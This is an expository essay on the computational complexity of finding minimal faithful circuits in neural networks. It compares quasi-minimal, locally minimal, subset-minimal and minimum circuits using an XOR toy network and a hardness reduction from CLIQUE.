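# Quasi-minimal circuits as explanations of neural networks

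## Circuits, faithfulness and the cost of searching for them

A circuit is a part of a neural network that reproduces some behaviour of the whole network. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's outputs by examining its internal parts. Training produces a great many numerical weights but no explanation of what they do. If a small part of the network produces the behaviour by itself, researchers can study that part and ignore the rest. The search for circuits is called circuit discovery. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) list several hoped-for uses, including safer systems, the detection of vulnerabilities, smaller networks that cost less to run, and insight into the domains networks are trained on.

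Researchers can read every weight of an artificial network and switch off any part of it, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) argue in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that this full access does not make questions about the parts computationally easy to answer. They call it folklore to infer from such access that finding the relevant part must be easy.

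### Networks and their parts

Most of the theory concerns the multilayer perceptron, a plain kind of network that also forms a building block of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Its units, called neurons, stand in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. In the version that Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, set out and later work adapted, the activation function inside the network is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: max(0, z), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The output neuron applies a step function, giving 1 if its total is zero or more and 0 otherwise, so the network answers yes or no. For layer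 i the rule is

hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ), with h₀ = x,

where x is the input, Wᵢ holds the weights, bᵢ the biases, and fᵢ is the activation function. M(x) denotes the final output of a network M.

A very small network illustrates the ideas. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons, *a* and *b*. Neuron *a* copies x₁ and neuron *b* copies x₂. The output neuron adds *a*, *b* and a bias of −1. The total is −1 when both inputs are 0, and zero or more otherwise, so the network outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

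A component is any unit that a researcher can keep or remove. Adolfi and colleagues work with single neurons. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, let the user choose, so a component may also be an attention head (a unit of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text) or a convolution filter (a pattern detector in an image network). A circuit is a subset of the components and the connections among them.

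The remaining components still need some output value, and the simplest method is to set their outputs to 0, which is called removal by zeroing or zero-ablation. If *b* is set to 0 in the small network, the output neuron receives *a* − 1 and outputs 1 exactly when x₁ is 1.

Zero is an arbitrary choice, as critics of the method have pointed out. A neuron whose output stays near 5 in ordinary use never outputs 0, so zeroing it gives the later layers a value they never received in training. Patching, the more general operation, replaces a component's activation with a chosen value, such as zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. The choice can change the function a circuit computes, even when the circuit keeps the same components. Fixing *b* at ½, its average over the four possible inputs, gives the same behaviour as fixing it at zero. But if *b* is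 fixed at 1, its value when x₂ is 1, the output neuron receives *a*, which is never negative, so the circuit outputs 1 on every input. Adolfi and colleagues accept the criticism of zeroing but still use it in part of their analysis, arguing that pruning a network this way is justified in at least some cases.

### Faithfulness, local and global

A circuit is faithful, or sufficient, if its output matches the full network's on the inputs under consideration. For a network that answers yes or no, matching can mean equality, C(x) = M(x), where C is the circuit and M is the full network. For a network with graded outputs, researchers require either that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance or that an average measure of the gap stay below a threshold. Hadad and colleagues express all such criteria as a single yes/no check, which returns true if a candidate circuit is faithful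 and false otherwise. Each use of this check is a faithfulness test, and the number of tests is the natural measure of how much work a search takes. The computation needed for a single test varies widely, from one run of the circuit on one input to a formal proof that covers infinitely many inputs.

A local query requires faithfulness only on given inputs, while a global query requires it on every possible input. In the small network, the circuit that omits *b* (by setting it to zero) agrees with the full network on three of the four inputs. On the fourth, where x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the network outputs 1 and the circuit outputs 0. A researcher whose test data lacked that input would not detect the error. Researchers call real cases of this sort "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified model matches the original on the test data but differs from it elsewhere.

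Global faithfulness is also much harder to check. A network with 30 binary inputs has 2³⁰ possible combinations of input values, a little over a billion, and without some cleverer argument, the only way to check is to run the circuit on all of them. Image and language models typically have far more than 30 inputs.

### Why small circuits

The whole network is a faithful circuit of itself, so faithfulness is trivial to achieve and explains nothing on its own. A faithful circuit is more interesting the more of the network it leaves out.

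One reason to want a small circuit is that it gives a short description. Hadad and colleagues report a common convention in the literature that smaller circuits are more interpretable than larger ones. This is plausible for human readers, but even a circuit of ten neurons can be baffling if nobody can tell what they compute.

The other reason is control. If a circuit has nothing to spare, a researcher knows in advance that removing any part of it will break the behaviour, and can use that to intervene. But this is true of the circuit in isolation and may not be true of the full network. When both inputs of the small network are 1, removing *a* from the circuit without *b* changes the output from 1 to 0, but removing *a* from the full network doesn't change the output, because *b* by itself still brings the total up to zero. Networks with a lot of redundancy will often behave like this, so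 breaking one circuit for a behaviour may not switch off that behaviour in a deployed model.

### The size of the search

Each component is either in the circuit or out of it, so a network with *n* components has 2ⁿ subsets. For *n* = 100, that is about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion subsets per second would need around 40 trillion years to test them all. A network has few components if it has only 100, even when each component is a whole attention head.

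A problem can be easy to solve even when it has a huge number of candidate solutions. The number of ways to connect a set of towns by road without loops grows exponentially with the number of towns, but a simple procedure quickly finds the cheapest network by repeatedly adding the cheapest remaining road that does not close a loop. The structure of the problem lets the procedure skip nearly all the candidate networks. Whether circuit discovery has similar structure is a question for computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input.

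### The vocabulary of hardness

Theorists usually turn a search into a yes/no question by adding a bound. Instead of asking for the smallest circuit, they ask whether the network has a faithful circuit of at most *u* neurons. As Barceló and colleagues note for similar questions, a proof that the yes/no question is hard also shows that the search is at least as hard. Anyone who could find the smallest circuit quickly could answer the yes/no question by comparing that circuit's size with *u*.

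An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Computer scientists call problems with such an algorithm tractable. Doubling the size of the network multiplies the work by a constant, which is four for *n*² steps. If the algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps instead, adding a single component doubles the work.

The class *NP* contains the yes/no questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. The local circuit question is in NP because a candidate circuit can be checked by counting its neurons, running it on the input and comparing its output with the network's. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The usual proof is a reduction, which quickly translates every instance of a known hard problem into an instance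 of the new one with the same answer. If a circuit search problem is NP-hard, there is probably no method that is both fast and correct on every network. A problem that is both NP-hard and in NP is *NP-complete*. Researchers can translate such a problem into Boolean satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, and use solvers that often do well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues recommend exploring this approach for several local queries.

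*coNP* is the counterpart of NP in which a "no" answer, rather than a "yes", comes with evidence that is easy to check. One example is deciding whether a given circuit is faithful on every binary input. A single input on which the circuit and the network disagree proves that it is not, and such an input is quick to check once found. Guaranteeing that none exists may take an enormous amount of work.

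The global search for a small circuit combines the two patterns. The task is to decide whether *there is* a circuit of at most *u* neurons such that *for every* input the outputs agree. Problems of this form make up *Σ₂ᵖ*, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Equivalently, these are the problems in NP when algorithms can also call an imaginary device that solves any NP problem instantly. Unlike with an NP problem, having the right circuit does not settle the question, because checking it is itself a coNP problem. Theorists do not expect that the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ can be translated efficiently into a single satisfiability problem and handed to a solver.

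A finer theory relates a problem's difficulty to specific features of the problem, such as the depth of the network or the size of the circuit. If *k* is the value of such a feature, the problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in *k* when an algorithm can solve it in f(*k*) · *n*ᶜ steps, where c is a constant and f depends only on *k* but may grow explosively. For example, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ · *n* steps needs about a billion steps when *k* = 10 and *n* is a million neurons, which a computer can do quickly. The problem is therefore feasible wherever *k* stays small. A *W[1]-hard* problem very probably has no algorithm of this kind, so keeping *k* small does not make it feasible in general. It may still have an algorithm that takes *n*ᵏ steps, but with the same numbers that would be 10⁶⁰ steps.

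The last resort is to accept an answer that is nearly right. Adolfi and colleagues call a problem *inapproximable* when several kinds of polynomial-time approximation are ruled out. One kind would return a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest. Another, a polynomial-time approximation scheme, would return a circuit within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, taking more computing time for smaller percentages. The others would be wrong on a few inputs, right with high probability, or always right but only usually fast. A fast method for an inapproximable problem cannot have any of these guarantees, although it may work well on the networks a practitioner studies. However, ruling out an approximation scheme does not by itself rule out a method that always stays within, for instance, twice the smallest size.

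### What a hardness proof leaves open

All of these results depend on unproven conjectures. The NP-hardness results imply intractability only if P ≠ NP, that is, if some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm. The W[1] results depend on a similar conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], where FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. Most theorists believe both conjectures, and decades of failed attempts to find fast algorithms support them.

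The results are also worst-case, so they only rule out an algorithm that succeeds quickly on every network. The proofs use artificial networks whose weights encode a problem about graphs or formulas. Circuits could be easier to find in trained networks, just as solvers handle many large instances of satisfiability even though it is NP-complete.

Adolfi and colleagues still use worst-case analysis, for two reasons. Researchers know too little about trained networks to say which helpful structure they have, so it makes sense to ask first what is solvable without assuming any. Adolfi and colleagues also hold that experiments support the worst-case results, since existing search methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or inconsistent with one another. The first reason seems methodologically sound to me, but the second is weaker because a poor search method can also fail on an easy problem.

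Redundancy is the most obvious structure that might help a search, because a search is more likely to find a circuit if many different circuits produce the same behaviour. But those circuits are then rival explanations, and the researcher has to say why one of them, rather than another, should be called *the* mechanism.

### A weaker demand

Adolfi and colleagues found that most of the circuit queries they studied are intractable, including the search for a smallest faithful circuit, and that restricting the network to be shallow does not remove the difficulty. They therefore proposed a more modest goal, quasi-minimality, which requires the search to return a faithful circuit and name one component whose removal makes that circuit unfaithful. For local queries they give a polynomial-time algorithm that always succeeds, while the global version remains an open problem. A quasi-minimal circuit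 may be nearly as large as the network it is supposed to explain, and every component except the named one may be superfluous.

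## Four kinds of minimality in a six-node network

Hadad and colleagues define four kinds of minimality, of which quasi-minimality is the weakest. The four kinds differ in what a researcher can conclude about removing one component from a circuit, removing several at once, or replacing the circuit with a smaller one from elsewhere in the network.

### The definitions and what they guarantee

A breaking point is a component of a faithful circuit whose removal, by itself, makes the circuit unfaithful. If the circuit stays faithful without a component, that component is superfluous. A faithful circuit is

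- *quasi-minimal* if at least one of its components is a breaking point;
- *locally minimal* if all of its components are breaking points;
- *subset-minimal* if no proper subset of it is faithful;
- *minimum* if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

| Kind of circuit | Removing one component | Removing several components | A smaller faithful circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
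| Quasi-minimal | Breaks it for at least one component; no guarantee for the rest | No guarantee | May exist, even inside this one |
| Locally minimal | Always breaks it | No guarantee | May exist, even inside this one |
| Subset-minimal | Always breaks it | Always breaks it | May exist, but must use some component from outside this one |
| Minimum | Always breaks it | Always breaks it | Cannot exist, though another of equal size may |

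For circuits with at least one component, each kind of minimality implies the weaker ones. A minimum circuit is subset-minimal because a faithful proper subset would be smaller. A subset-minimal circuit is locally minimal because removing one component leaves a proper subset, which cannot be faithful. A locally minimal circuit is quasi-minimal because all its components are breaking points, and quasi-minimality requires only one. The last implication can fail for the empty circuit. If a network gives the same output whatever its components do, the empty circuit is faithful, and it is locally minimal because it has no component to fail the test, but it is not quasi-minimal because it has no breaking point. Hadad and colleagues assume that the empty circuit is unfaithful when they prove that their searches reach a quasi-minimal circuit.

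Their formal definition of subset-minimality requires that removing any set of components smaller than the whole circuit breaks faithfulness. Read literally, this includes the empty set. Removing nothing never breaks a faithful circuit, so no circuit would qualify. Their examples show that they mean non-empty sets.

### Two sets of names

Adolfi and colleagues use some of the same words differently. They call a circuit "minimal" if it is subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of its neurons also has the required property. Their "minimum" circuit is the smallest one in the network with that property, which Hadad and colleagues call "cardinally minimal". Adolfi and colleagues have no separate name for a locally minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues added that notion and named it after the local optimum in optimization, a solution that no small change improves.

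The word "local" is the most likely to cause confusion. Adolfi and colleagues use it to describe the inputs on which a circuit must be faithful, so their "minimal local sufficient circuit" is a subset-minimal circuit for a given input. This is a stronger condition than being locally minimal for the same input.

The two groups' definitions of "quasi-minimal" differ in one way. Adolfi and colleagues require the search to identify the breaking point, whereas Hadad and colleagues only require that one exist. Given only a quasi-minimal circuit of a thousand neurons, a researcher might have to test nearly all of them to find one whose removal breaks it.

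Local minimality is enough for a researcher who only wants to break a circuit. Subset-minimality also guarantees that the circuit contains no smaller explanation, which matters more for understanding the mechanism than for finding a place to intervene.

### The XOR network

Hadad and colleagues use a toy network built on exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕) to distinguish the four notions. The XOR of a list of bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Equal terms therefore cancel in pairs (x ⊕ x = 0), and zeros have no effect (x ⊕ 0 = x).

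The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The output is the XOR of all six. The two copies of x₁ cancel, the two copies of x₁ ⊕ x₂ cancel, v₆ adds nothing, and x₂ remains. Running the network on its four possible inputs confirms this:

| x₁ | x₂ | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
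| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A neural network can compute XOR on binary inputs with two ReLU neurons, since x₁ ⊕ x₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Hadad and colleagues do not count these ReLUs as components. Only v₁ to v₆ can be removed, and the final XOR always stays in place. Removing a component sets it to 0, which has the same effect as deleting it from the XOR. Faithfulness here is global and exact, so a circuit must output x₂ on all four inputs.

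The circuit {v₁} outputs x₂ and has one component. The only smaller circuit is the empty one, which always outputs 0, so {v₁} is a minimum circuit.

The circuit {v₂, v₄} outputs x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂), which is also x₂. Alone, v₂ gives x₁ and v₄ gives x₁ ⊕ x₂, and neither equals x₂ on every input. The circuit is therefore subset-minimal, but it is twice the size of {v₁}. Removing nodes from it can't produce {v₁}, because v₁ is not in it. The circuit {v₁} copies x₂, while {v₂, v₄} mixes x₂ with x₁ and then uses a second copy of x₁ to undo the mixing. Two researchers who each found a different one of these circuits would therefore disagree about whether x₁ plays a part in the mechanism.

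The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} outputs x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ = x₂. Without v₁ it outputs 0, and without either v₂ or v₃ it outputs x₁ ⊕ x₂, so every component is a breaking point and the circuit is locally minimal. It is not subset-minimal, because removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves {v₁}, which still outputs x₂. The components v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other, but testing one component at a time would make both look indispensable.

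Hadad and colleagues offer {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as an example of a circuit that is quasi-minimal and nothing stronger. They call v₁ its single essential component and note that the others can be removed in various combinations. But those combinations are pairs, v₂ with v₃ or v₄ with v₅. Removing just one component always breaks the circuit: without v₁ it outputs 0, without v₂ or v₃ it outputs x₁ ⊕ x₂, and without v₄ or v₅ it outputs x₁. So the circuit is also locally minimal. The whole network is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because v₆ is superfluous in it and the other five components are breaking points.

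### Counting the circuits

Hadad and colleagues pick out one circuit for each notion, but the network is small enough to classify all 2⁶ = 64 subsets.

If a circuit contains v₁, then v₁ supplies x₂, and the contributions from v₂, v₃, v₄ and v₅ must cancel out. This happens only if the circuit contains both or neither of v₂ and v₃, and both or neither of v₄ and v₅, which allows four combinations. If a circuit does not contain v₁, the other components must supply x₂, which they do only if the circuit contains exactly one of v₂ and v₃ and exactly one of v₄ and v₅. That allows four more combinations. Since v₆ can be present or absent in each case, there are 16 faithful circuits.

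Each of v₁ to v₅ outputs 1 on some input, so removing it changes the circuit's output there. Every one of them is therefore a breaking point of any faithful circuit that contains it, and v₆ never is. This settles the classification:

| Faithful circuits | Number | Strongest notion they satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| {v₁} | 1 | Minimum |
| {v₂, v₄}, {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄}, {v₃, v₅} | 4 | Subset-minimal |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃}, {v₁, v₄, v₅}, {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} | 3 | Locally minimal |
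| Any of the eight circuits above with v₆ added | 8 | Quasi-minimal |

The stronger notions imply the weaker ones, so the totals accumulate down the table. Of the 16 circuits, 1 is minimum, 5 are subset-minimal, 8 are locally minimal and all 16 are quasi-minimal. Quasi-minimality and local minimality differ in this network only because of the useless component v₆. Hadad and colleagues omit v₆ from one formula for the network in their appendix. The omission does not affect the output, but without v₆ in the network, every faithful circuit would be locally minimal and the example would no longer separate the two notions.

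### What quasi-minimality can fail to exclude

Every faithful circuit in the XOR network is quasi-minimal, so quasi-minimality doesn't rule any of them out. A search method could return the entire network, name v₁ as the breaking point, and satisfy the definition. If a thousand more components that always output 0 were added, the whole network would have 1,006 components, 1,001 of them superfluous, and would still be quasi-minimal. The number of locally minimal circuits would remain 8.

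A faithful circuit fails to be quasi-minimal only if all of its components are superfluous. That can happen when components back each other up. Take the two-neuron network from earlier, which outputs 1 if *a* or *b* is 1, and require faithfulness only on the input where both are 1. Either neuron is enough by itself, so {*a*, *b*} has no breaking point and is not quasi-minimal. Quasi-minimality excludes this circuit, but it is a weak requirement, because a single component without a backup makes a faithful circuit of any size quasi-minimal.

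Local minimality can also overstate how compact a circuit is, and not only in networks made of XORs. In one of their proofs, Hadad and colleagues construct a network whose input x ranges over the interval from 0 to 1. One hidden unit passes x on unchanged. The others come in pairs, pᵢ and qᵢ, which both compute ReLU(x), and the output unit adds the first member of each pair and subtracts the second:

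g(x) = x + (p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) + … + (pₘ − qₘ) = x.

Zeroing any one hidden unit changes the output to 0 or 2x, so every hidden unit is a breaking point. This remains true with a thousand pairs, when the network has 2,001 hidden units, even though the unit that passes on x can produce the correct output alone. The gap in size between a locally minimal circuit and the smallest one can therefore be arbitrarily large. The pairs are artificial, but any network with both positive and negative weights can have components that offset one another.

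### Dependence on the faithfulness test

Hadad and colleagues define minimality relative to whatever test of faithfulness a researcher chooses. In the XOR network, changing the test changes which circuits are minimal. Suppose removing a component fixes it at 1 instead of 0. Fixing v₆ at 1 flips the output on every input, so the component that was always superfluous becomes a breaking point of the whole network. The circuit {v₁} is no longer faithful, because its five missing components contribute five 1s and flip its output. Adding v₆ makes it faithful again, since the remaining four 1s cancel. The resulting circuit, {v₁, v₆}, ties with {v₂, v₄} and the three similar pairs for the smallest size.

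This example returns to zeroing but requires faithfulness only on the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1. On this input v₁, v₄ and v₅ output 1 and the other components output 0, so a circuit is faithful when it contains an odd number of those three. The circuit {v₄} is therefore a minimum circuit for this input, even though it computes x₁ ⊕ x₂ and gives the wrong output whenever x₁ = 1.

| Faithfulness test | Faithful | Quasi-minimal | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Minimum |
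|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four inputs, removed components set to 0 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| All four inputs, removed components set to 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Only x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, removed components set to 0 | 32 | 32 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The components and the final XOR are the same in all three rows, so a claim that a circuit is minimal is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs and the patching values. Quasi-minimality excludes nothing in any row.

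### Monotone faithfulness

The trouble with local minimality comes from components that break a circuit's faithfulness when added separately but not when added together. Adding v₂ to the faithful circuit {v₁} gives {v₁, v₂}, which outputs x₁ ⊕ x₂ and is unfaithful. Adding v₃ as well makes the circuit faithful again. Faithfulness is *monotone* if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful, that is, if C′ is faithful whenever C ⊆ C′ and C is faithful.

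Under monotonicity, local minimality and subset-minimality coincide. One direction holds in any case, because every subset-minimal circuit is locally minimal. For the other, the proof takes two lines and uses the central step of an argument by Hadad and colleagues:

1. Suppose C is locally minimal but has a faithful proper subset C′, and pick a component i that is in C but not in C′.
2. Then C′ is contained in C without i, so by monotonicity C without i is faithful, which contradicts the assumption that i is a breaking point.

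When faithfulness is monotone, a researcher who finds that removing each component on its own breaks a circuit also knows that removing any combination of them would break it. For a circuit of 20 components, 20 faithfulness tests are then enough, instead of more than a million. Hadad and colleagues prove that certain combinations of input ranges and patching values make faithfulness monotone, but it is not always monotone, and the XOR network is a counterexample.

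Monotonicity also makes a quasi-minimal circuit more informative. By the same reasoning, if i is a breaking point of C, every faithful circuit inside C must contain i, so further trimming cannot remove i without losing faithfulness. Without monotonicity, a smaller faithful circuit may omit i. In the XOR network, v₁ is a breaking point of the whole network, yet {v₂, v₄} is faithful without it. Since {v₁} is also faithful, no component of that network belongs to every faithful circuit.

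The other distinctions remain. Consider a network with three hidden neurons, *p*, *q* and *r*, which all output 1 on the input of interest. The output neuron computes 2*p* + *q* + *r* − 2 and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. Removing a neuron sets its output to 0. Adding a neuron to a circuit never lowers the total, so faithfulness on this input is monotone. The faithful circuits are {*p*}, {*p*, *q*}, {*p*, *r*}, {*q*, *r*} and the full set.

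The full set has no breaking point, because any two of the three neurons still bring the total to zero or more. In {*p*, *q*}, *p* is a breaking point and *q* is superfluous, so the circuit is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal. The same is true of {*p*, *r*}. Both {*p*} and {*q*, *r*} are subset-minimal, but only {*p*} is minimum. A search that removed *p* first would end at {*q*, *r*}, where any further removal breaks the circuit. To reach {*p*}, it would have to put *p* back and remove *q* and *r*.

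## Why the smallest sufficient circuit is hard to find

The simplest form of the search takes a multilayer perceptron M, one input x and a size limit u. The task is to return a circuit C of at most u neurons with C(x) = M(x), or to report that none exists. Adolfi and colleagues call this the bounded local sufficient circuit problem. A fast algorithm for it could also find a minimum circuit quickly, by halving the range of possible limits at each step. A network of a thousand neurons would take about ten steps.

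Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard. The proof reduces CLIQUE, a standard NP-complete problem about graphs, to it. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of the pairs. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair has an edge, and CLIQUE is the problem of deciding whether a given graph contains a clique of k vertices. Such a clique has k(k−1)/2 edges, the most that k vertices can have between them.

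### Turning a graph into a network

The reduction builds a network with one neuron for each vertex, one for each edge, and two more for input and output. The neurons stand in four layers:

| Layer | Neurons | Bias | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | The input, which is 1 |
| Vertex | One per vertex | 0 | The input neuron |
| Edge | One per edge | −1 | The neurons of its two endpoints |
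| Output | 1 | −(k(k−1)/2 − 1) | Every edge neuron |

All of these connections have weight 1. Each vertex neuron copies the input and outputs 1. An edge neuron adds its two endpoints and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 if the circuit keeps both endpoints and 0 otherwise. The output neuron counts the active edge neurons and subtracts k(k−1)/2 − 1. Its total is positive exactly when at least k(k−1)/2 edge neurons are active.

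In this proof, an output total counts as 1 if it is positive and as 0 otherwise. The step function described earlier also turns a total of zero into 1, and the same proof works with that function if the output bias is lower by 1.

A circuit may not drop the input or output neuron. The size limit is

u = k(k−1)/2 + k + 2,

which pays for the edges of a clique, its vertices and the two compulsory neurons. If the graph has a clique of k vertices, the matching neurons form a faithful circuit that uses up the limit exactly.

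Conversely, any faithful circuit must contain k(k−1)/2 active edge neurons and the neurons of all their endpoints. Fewer than k vertices cannot have that many edges between them, so the circuit contains at least k vertex neurons, and the size limit allows no more. The circuit therefore has exactly k vertices with k(k−1)/2 edges between them, so those vertices form a clique.

The argument applies only when the full network outputs 1, which requires the graph to have at least k(k−1)/2 edges. With fewer edges, the full network outputs 0, and so does a circuit made of just the input and output neurons. This doesn't affect the result, because a graph with too few edges has no clique of size k, so the answer is "no" without any search.

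In their proof, Adolfi and colleagues also limit the circuit's depth and width, but the proof relies only on the limit on the number of neurons. The local problem is in NP because a candidate circuit is easy to check on one input. Since the problem is also NP-hard, it is NP-complete.

### A network of ten neurons

In one example graph, vertices 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and a fourth edge joins 3 to 4. The network has 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 neurons. With k = 3, the output bias is −2 and the size limit is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. In the full network all four edge neurons output 1, so the output neuron's total is 4 − 2 = 2 and the network outputs 1.

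A faithful circuit needs three active edges. There are four ways to choose three edges out of four, and each choice gives one circuit with nothing to spare:

| Edges kept | Vertices kept | Total at the output | Neurons | Strongest notion satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 8 | Minimum |
| 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 9 | Subset-minimal |
| 1–2, 1–3, 3–4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 9 | Subset-minimal |
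| 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 9 | Subset-minimal |

The triangle circuit is minimum because three active edges need at least three vertices, and three plus three plus two is eight.

The second circuit is a star whose three edges meet at vertex 3. Removing any of its edge neurons leaves two active edges and a total of 0, which counts as output 0. Removing a vertex neuron switches off at least one edge neuron, so the output is again 0. No weight in the network is negative, so adding neurons never lowers the total, and faithfulness on this input is monotone. Checking single removals is therefore enough to show that the star circuit is subset-minimal. However, it has one more neuron than the triangle circuit, and removing neurons cannot turn it into the triangle circuit because it lacks the neuron for edge 1–2.

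A search that starts with the whole network and deletes superfluous neurons one by one can end with eight neurons or nine. If it first deletes the neuron for edge 3–4 or for vertex 4, it ends with the eight neurons of the triangle. If it first deletes the neuron for any edge of the triangle, it ends with nine. (The whole network is already quasi-minimal, because removing vertex 3 leaves a single active edge.) The right first deletion is easy to see on a graph with four vertices, but on a graph with thousands, knowing which edges to keep amounts to knowing where the clique is.

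### Shallow networks and small circuits

Finding the smallest sufficient circuit probably remains hard even when most of the obvious features of the network and circuit are kept small. The CLIQUE network has only four layers, one input neuron and one output neuron, and no weight above 1. Its largest bias depends only on k, as do the depth, width and size of the circuit to be found. A method whose running time grew faster than polynomially only in those features would therefore solve CLIQUE in f(k) · nᶜ steps. CLIQUE is W[1]-hard in k, so such a method very probably does not exist.

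Even a researcher who expects the circuit to be small, say 57 neurons (the limit for k = 10), has no general method for finding it whose running time grows only mildly with the size of the rest of the network.

The network's width does grow with the graph. Bounding both depth and width makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable, but only because it limits the total number of neurons, and so the number of subsets to try. Exhaustive search is therefore practical only when the network has few components (20 neurons have about a million subsets) or when researchers treat large blocks of it as single components.

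### Settling for nearly the smallest

Adolfi and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, use a padding argument to rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit within d neurons of the smallest, which a researcher might have accepted in place of the minimum. They build a larger network from d + 1 copies of the main part of the CLIQUE network, connected so that an approximate solution to the whole contains an exact solution to one copy. If d is 5, there are six copies and at most five surplus neurons, so at least one copy has no surplus, and the method would find the clique in that copy.

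When the permitted error is a percentage, the proof requires a different argument, because adding copies increases the permitted error along with the size of the smallest circuit. This proof starts from vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest vertices that touch every edge of a graph. It uses a network with one neuron per vertex and two per edge, plus an input neuron and an output neuron. A circuit must keep both neurons of every edge and the neurons of a vertex cover, so a cover of k vertices gives a circuit of 2|E| + k + 2 neurons, where |E| is the number of edges.

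The proof then uses only graphs in which each vertex has at most B edges, for some fixed B. Each vertex can cover at most B edges, so every cover has at least |E|/B vertices and makes up a sizeable share of the circuit. A circuit within a small percentage of the minimum size would therefore give a cover that is also within a small percentage of its minimum. For these graphs, a polynomial-time approximation scheme for vertex cover would imply P = NP.

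This second proof relies on a stricter idea of a circuit than the CLIQUE proof does. On the input it uses, every vertex neuron already outputs 0, so a circuit that removes them all by setting them to 0 would still give the right output. The proof excludes such circuits by requiring each edge to keep a connection to at least one of its endpoints. If removal only means zeroing, the NP-hardness proof still holds, but this proof does not establish its result as written, and ruling out an approximation scheme would require another construction.

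Adolfi and colleagues also rule out the three probabilistic kinds of approximation, which allow rare errors or occasional slow runs. They only sketch the argument, which combines NP-hardness with further conjectures that most theorists accept.

Although the smallest circuit is hard to find, it remains possible to guarantee one within some fixed multiple of the minimum size, and for the CLIQUE networks this is easy. Deleting superfluous neurons until only necessary ones remain produces a circuit with exactly k(k−1)/2 edge neurons and at most two vertex neurons for each edge neuron. This circuit is always less than three times the minimum size. For k = 10, every faithful circuit has at least 57 neurons, and this procedure leaves at most 45 + 90 + 2 = 137.

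### Counting circuits

If small faithful circuits were abundant, a search might find one by chance. Adolfi and colleagues therefore ask how hard it is to count them. The relevant class is #P ("sharp P"), which contains problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check. Its hardest members are at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

Counting the faithful circuits within a size limit is #P-complete for local queries and #P-hard for global ones, and it stays hard when depth and most of the other features are small. The CLIQUE reduction proves most of these cases. Each clique of k vertices corresponds to exactly one faithful circuit at the size limit, so anyone who could count the circuits could count the cliques. The ten-neuron network, for example, has one triangle and one faithful circuit of eight neurons.

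A researcher doesn't need an exact count to learn whether circuits are common, though. In the ten-neuron network, the input and output neurons are fixed, and 7 of the 2⁸ = 256 subsets of the other eight neurons are faithful. Random sampling would soon suggest a figure near 3 percent. Sampling fails when faithful circuits are so rare that none appears in the sample, but then a blind search would fail too. The counting results show that there is no general way to measure abundance exactly, but they give little reason to think that circuits are scarce.

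### Requiring faithfulness on every input

The global problem adds one quantifier to the local one:

- local: ∃C with |C| ≤ u such that C(x) = M(x), for the given x;
- global: ∃C with |C| ≤ u such that ∀x, C(x) = M(x).

The CLIQUE network is enough to show that the global problem is NP-hard. It has one binary input, so checking every input means checking only 0 and 1, which adds almost no work. On input 0, no vertex or edge neuron is active, and the full network and all its circuits output 0. The same circuits are therefore faithful locally and globally.

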